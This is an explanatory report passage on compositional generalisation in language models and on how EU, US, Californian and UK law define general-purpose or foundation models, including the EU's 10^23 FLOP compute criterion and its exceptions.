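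This experiment tests less than SCAN does because the questions are independent, so the model does not have to combine their answers. But it shows that success on each question separately is not enough to predict success on all of them together.

### Showing that a combination is new

Researchers can call a combination new only if they know it was absent from the training data. The simplest way to be sure is to create all the data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) generated 40,000 artificial facts and set aside 2,000 of them. The network learned those 2,000 only as single facts, and the test questions required it to combine them, so it could not succeed by remembering the combinations.

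*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that most analyses of when compositional generalisation appears use supervised training or tightly controlled settings, and so do not show how it develops in modern language models. Redhardt and colleagues also used artificial tasks, because nobody knows the full set of parts and rules behind most real data.

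The training data of commercial models are usually secret, so researchers have to reduce the risk of memorised answers in other ways. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose subject might have appeared alongside the answer during training. For example, when asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model that has often seen her name near "United States" could guess the answer without working out the year.

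Tests with invented facts give stronger evidence of composition. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on such facts. Without writing out the steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The success is clear evidence because no document could have contained the answer. The failure is harder to interpret, because facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be harder to use than facts that appeared in many contexts during pretraining.

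Arithmetic partly avoids the problem of test questions appearing in the training data. There are only 810,000 ways to multiply two three-digit numbers, so a model could have seen many of them. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to multiply two ten-digit numbers, far more than any training set could contain, so a randomly chosen pair is almost certainly new. Few other subjects have an unlimited supply of questions with answers that are easy to check.

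### Written steps, tools and the model's own ability

Whether a model passes a test of composition often depends on the software around it. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies harnesses, the programs that determine what a model sees and which tools it can use. In the paper's main example, the Recursive Language Model, a long text stays in a file outside the model. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces and sends them to fresh copies of a model. Each copy gets a short, familiar task, even if the whole task is unlike anything in training.

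They trained a network with and without this harness on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the harness, results on long tasks closely followed those on short ones. Without it, the network improved on the short tasks but much less on the long ones. The recurrent networks tested on SCAN had also failed on longer sequences. These results suggest that the right harness can largely fix that weakness without a new network design.

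Whether the harness helps depends on the model inside it. Zhang and colleagues compared two models on eight sets of long-text tasks before giving either model any extra training. The harness raised the average score of Qwen3.8-27B from 30.5 to 46.1 but lowered that of the older Qwen3-30B from 22.6 to 15.3. The older model was apparently not good enough at dividing up the tasks.

A model can reasonably get credit for the steps it writes out, because its own weights produce them. If it uses a calculator, it deserves credit for choosing the right operations but not for the multiplication. Credit is harder to divide when the model has learned from another model how to split up a task. To improve Qwen3.8-27B, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 work out a suitable method for each set of tasks, then trained the model on examples of those methods. The model's average score rose to 58.5, but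 Opus had worked out how to divide the tasks.

A customer who buys the whole system may not care which part did the composing. Someone comparing two foundation models should test both in the same harness, and also report results for immediate answers and for written reasoning without tools. A model that succeeds only with tools may still be a good base for agents, but it would be a poor choice for a product that has to answer at once.

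None of these results makes compositional generalisation a good criterion for foundation models. Requiring it could exclude GPT-3, which failed on longer multiplications even after extensive fine-tuning. Redhardt and colleagues' small networks succeeded on new combinations but could do only one family of artificial tasks.

### Red wine and red onions

Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that compositionality can limit expressivity, because some wholes are more than the sum of their parts. They give the example that "red wine" is not the same as "red onion". A strictly compositional model would give "red" one meaning and reuse it with every noun. This works for red cars and red doors, but a red onion is purple, so the model would have to learn that as an exception.

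Relying on context can also cause errors. A model that learns a separate meaning of "red" for every noun may have no idea what a red giraffe would look like. Bommasani and colleagues recommend seeking a better balance between composition and context. The tests of localism and overgeneralisation can help measure that balance. The localism test shows how much the surrounding words affect a phrase, and the overgeneralisation test shows whether a model keeps applying a rule where an exception is correct.

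## Legal definitions: generality and training compute

If the law counts an AI model as general-purpose, a company that sells it in the European Union must document how it built the model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft released for comment by the AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models. The company therefore needs a definition it can apply to its own model, ideally before it pays for the training.

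### From "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

The first proposal for the EU's AI Act, in 2021, had no chapter on such models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added one during negotiations (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025).

In June 2023, the Parliament proposed rules for "foundation models". Its definition, which the law firm Fieldfisher reproduces, covers models that were trained on broad data at scale, were "designed for generality of output" and can be adapted to many tasks. The criteria for training data and adaptability closely follow the abstract of the Stanford report. The design criterion is new and concerns what the developer intended to build.

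The final EU AI Act of 2024 dropped the term "foundation model". Article 3(63) instead defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many downstream systems or applications. Training on a large amount of data with self-supervision appears only as an example, after the words "including where". The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

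The most important change is that the final wording requires competence instead of adaptability. OpenAI's base model davinci-002, which scored very low on Burden and colleagues' measure of generality, fits the Parliament's wording well but probably not the final wording. The requirement that a model can be part of downstream systems keeps some of the idea of a foundation, but a company can build a product around a model without adapting it.

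The other two changes widen the definition. A model with narrow training data can qualify if it turns out to be general. A developer also cannot avoid the law by arguing that it designed the model for a single purpose, because the Act refers to the generality a model displays, regardless of what its makers intended.

Recitals 97 to 99 explain the definition. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but do not impose duties. The first of these, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97*, bases the definition on a model's "key functional characteristics" and distinguishes models from AI systems, which need further components such as a user interface. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

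Recital 98 comes closest to a test. Under it, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. The article mentions this kind of training only as an example, while the recital makes it part of the criterion. But the recital does not define "a large amount of data", so a developer with a billion-parameter model still could not tell whether the model qualified.

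### The threshold of 10²³ FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a threshold for training compute. Under their main criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate written or spoken language, or images or video from text. The Commission counts computer code as text.

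The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In the Commission's view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The Commission accepts that image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of picture.

The AI Office's draft of April 2025 had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, for models that generate text or images. Both the draft and the final guidelines estimate how much compute developers typically use to train a model of about a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The draft used four models, whose training took between 3 × 10²¹ and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The final guidelines use eight, whose training took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

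The Commission explains in a footnote that academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained several of the earlier examples purely for research. It removed those examples because it considered them unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover, and this change in the sample raised the threshold tenfold. Neither set of calculations measured what the models could do. The figure of 10²³ FLOP therefore describes common commercial practice in 2025, and there is no evidence that generality begins there.

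The law firm Freshfields noted that fewer models would qualify than companies had expected from the draft. Even so, The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level of compute, and another 126 possibly above it.

The threshold's legal weight also changed. The draft guidelines treated it as a rebuttable presumption: a model above it was general-purpose unless evidence showed otherwise. The final version calls it an "indicative criterion", as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes in a comparison of the two texts. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that ignored the threshold would be taking a considerable risk.

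### Calculating training compute

For most large language models, the guidelines use the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because each weight takes part in about two operations when the network processes a token and about four more when training works out how to change the weights. The formula ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is a small part of the total unless the model is small and its input very long.

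For a model with one billion parameters, the threshold corresponds to

D = 10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹³

or about 17 trillion tokens. That is almost exactly the amount of text in the first two training stages of the largest K2-Horizon model. A larger model reaches the line with less text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One billion parameters, at the line | 1 billion | 16.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | At the line |
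| "Model A" in the guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No |
| "Model C" in the guidelines | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | No |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | Yes |

Models A and C show how the Commission's test departs from recital 98. Model C has fewer than a billion parameters but is above the compute threshold, while Model A has almost four billion and is below it. Training compute is estimated by multiplying the number of parameters by the amount of training data, so a large amount of data can make up for a small network.

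A company can also calculate compute from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the number of operations each chip could perform per second at its peak, and U is the share of that peak it achieved. One image generator in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours, on chips with a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 50% utilisation, the result is

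200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP

which is barely above the line. The draft assumed 56% utilisation for the same figures and arrived at 1.2 × 10²³. At 46%, the model would be just below the line. The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%, so for models this close to the threshold, the answer can depend on a reasonable guess about utilisation.

The company also has to decide which operations to include. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. If a company trains a small model on answers from a much larger one, a method called distillation, the compute used to train the larger model does not count. Training a one-billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens of such answers therefore counts as 3 × 10²² FLOP.

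### Exceptions in both directions

The European Commission calls the criterion "not an absolute rule" in its answers to common questions. In exceptional cases, a model above the threshold is not general-purpose because it lacks significant generality or cannot do a wide range of tasks competently, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose because it has that generality and competence.

Speech transcription is the clearest example of the first exception. A model trained to transcribe speech using 10²⁴ FLOP meets the criterion, because it generates text and its training used ten times the required compute. But the Commission concludes that the model is not general-purpose if transcribing speech is all it can do competently. It reaches the same conclusion about models that only read text aloud or only compose music from written prompts. The developer of a transcriber like Whisper would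 therefore be exempt from the duties, even if it trained the model with far more compute than the threshold.

A weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has enough compute, but it fails the criterion without needing an exception because it does not produce language, or images or video from text. The Commission adds that the model's narrow range of tasks confirms this result. The same example covers models of "physical systems". A model that met Choi and colleagues' demanding definition for computational science, which covers many problems, shapes and conditions, would also fail the criterion, and its developer would have to consider whether it was general enough to count anyway.

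Some of the Commission's examples fit the criterion badly. The Commission treats a model that only increases image resolution as meeting the criterion, then exempts it because it is narrow. But the criterion mentions only images generated from text, and such a model starts from an image. The reasoning fits the draft criterion, which covered any model that generated images.

It is also unclear why a music generator is narrow if an image generator is not, since both can produce work on many subjects in many styles. Deciding whether "making music" is one task or many is the same counting problem that Uuk and colleagues found in earlier drafts of the Act, and the guidelines offer no method for solving it.

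The second exception is even less clear, because the final guidelines give no example of a general-purpose model below the threshold. The draft had a closer example, a model trained only on speech, which fell outside the draft's presumption because it generated neither text nor images. The AI Office concluded that it should count as general-purpose because benchmarks showed it could do about as much as general-purpose text models. The final guidelines include spoken language in the main criterion, so this example is no longer an exception.

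### Later training and other companies' changes

A legal definition also has to specify when one model becomes another. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run, and treats it as the same model whatever the same company does to it afterwards. If a developer fine-tunes its base model into an assistant, the two are therefore legally one model, although Bommasani and colleagues would have called the assistant an adaptation of the base model.

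A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For GPT-3, a third is about 10²³ FLOP, or further training on about 100 billion tokens. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the 392,000 short examples of MNLI would use a tiny fraction of that. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its changes and the new training data.

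### The systemic-risk threshold and the position in late 2026

The Act itself sets a second, much higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If training took more compute than this, the law presumes that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it may pose "systemic risk". The developer then has further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. A model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would reach this threshold after training on about 9.5 trillion tokens.

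Here the company bears the burden of showing that the presumption is wrong. It also has to count more of its compute, including what it uses to generate private training data. If it generates 100 artificial examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100.

Most of the pressure for change has been on this higher threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, based on an internal note, that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and governments.

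The 2026 revision of the Act did not change the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63). The amending regulation, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes the Act's list of definitions only by rewording "safety component" and adding two categories of smaller company. A marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) also shows Article 3(63) unchanged.

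The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested official technical standards for these models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, so there is no such standard to replace the compute test.

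### Definitions in the United States and Britain

The United States kept the term "foundation model" but focused more on danger. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is applicable in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to be very good, or easily modified to become very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

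This definition is closer to the Stanford one than the AI Act's is, because its phrase about modification covers abilities that further training could bring out. A developer could not avoid the definition by adding safeguards that stopped users from reaching a dangerous ability. However, a harmless model would not be a dual-use foundation model, even if it were broad, adaptable and widely used.

Until officials could write more detailed technical conditions, the order required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The EU guidelines use the same number to identify general models, whereas the order used it to catch specialised models that might be dangerous. A DNA model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP would have exceeded the American threshold but would not meet the EU criterion, because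 it cannot generate language. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced in December 2023, used a similar definition but set a lower size, generally at least a billion parameters. It kept the condition about dangerous abilities, although the bill mainly aimed to make developers disclose information such as their sources of training data. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

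California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a foundation model in nearly the same words as a European Parliament proposal that the EU later abandoned. The model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. California left out the Parliament's phrase "at scale" and addressed size through a separate category, the "frontier model", which is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law's duties apply to developers of frontier models, with stricter duties for those with annual revenues above $500 million.

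California therefore does not use compute to decide whether a model is general. A chess program trained with 10²⁷ operations would not be a frontier model, because it is not a foundation model. However, the compute threshold may miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Faisal reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so some of the most capable models in the world may not be "frontier models" in California, unless the later training that the law includes brings their total above the threshold.

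In a 2023 report on competition between foundation model developers, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority defined a foundation model as a type of AI technology that is trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks and operations. "Vast" refers to volume, whereas the Stanford group's "broad" suggests variety, so a dataset of thousands of near-identical human genomes would fit the authority's wording better than Stanford's. The difference matters little for a market study, because the authority was describing an industry and did not impose duties on everyone whose model fitted the definition.

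| Text | Training data | Range of use | Size or compute | Further condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2023 | Broad, at scale | Adaptable to many tasks | No figure | Designed for generality | Replaced before adoption |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | Large amount, as an example | Competent at many tasks | No figure | Can be part of downstream systems | In force |
| Commission guidelines | No separate condition | Many tasks, checked in exceptional cases | More than 10²³ FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | Not binding |
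| Executive Order 14110 | Broad | Many contexts | Tens of billions of parameters | Dangerous abilities | Revoked in 2025 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, 2023 | Broad | Many contexts | Generally a billion parameters | Dangerous abilities | Lapsed in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Broad | Adaptable to many tasks | More than 10²⁶ operations for frontier models only | Designed for generality | Took effect in 2026 |
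| UK competition authority | Vast amounts | Adaptable to many tasks | No figure | None | Description in a market study |

None of these definitions requires emergence or compositionality, or requires a developer to show that pretraining helped. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists a model's scalability, the number of tasks it can do without additional training, and how well it can learn new ones, but only among the things the Commission may consider when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A model can be general-purpose without meeting any of these criteria.

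### Compute as a stand-in for generality

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. One reason is that compute does not measure the variety of the training data. Model G in the guidelines has 2.6 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. The formula counts this as about 10 trillion tokens and gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The repetition may have improved the model, but it did not broaden the training data. A single pass would have taken about 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold.

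Compute can also rank models in the wrong order. LLaMA-13B did better than GPT-3 on MMLU's exam questions, yet only GPT-3 is above the compute threshold. LLaMA-13B might still count under the second exception, but its developer would have to determine that without relying on the threshold. Such cases should become more common as training methods improve.

Other models fail the criterion because of what they produce, however much compute is used to train them. TabPFN and Segment Anything are both general within their fields, but neither produces language or generates images from text. The Commission could argue that the Act requires a wide range of distinct tasks, and that predicting columns in tables, as TabPFN does, is only one. But a statistician who uses TabPFN for medical records and loan applications might count these as separate tasks.

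Regulators accept these errors because compute is much easier to check than ability. A developer knows in advance how many parameters its model will have and how much text it will use, so it can estimate compute before training starts by multiplying the two. A capability test needs a finished model, and its result may change with the wording of the prompts. In its 2025 draft, the AI Office called benchmarks "still too immature" to classify models reliably. The Commission was particularly concerned about the burden on smaller companies, but it has left open the use of benchmarks in future.

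A developer can also make a model look weaker by having it answer poorly in a test, whereas hiding a large training run means falsifying records of chips and electricity. But a compute threshold has less of an advantage for models near the threshold or with unusual uses, because applying the exceptions requires the judgment about generality that the threshold was supposed to avoid. Suppose a company trains a 13-billion-parameter model with 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, and the model can translate, write code and answer exam questions reasonably well. The company still has to judge whether this amounts to "significant generality", and the guidelines do not specify which tasks to test or how many the model would have to pass.
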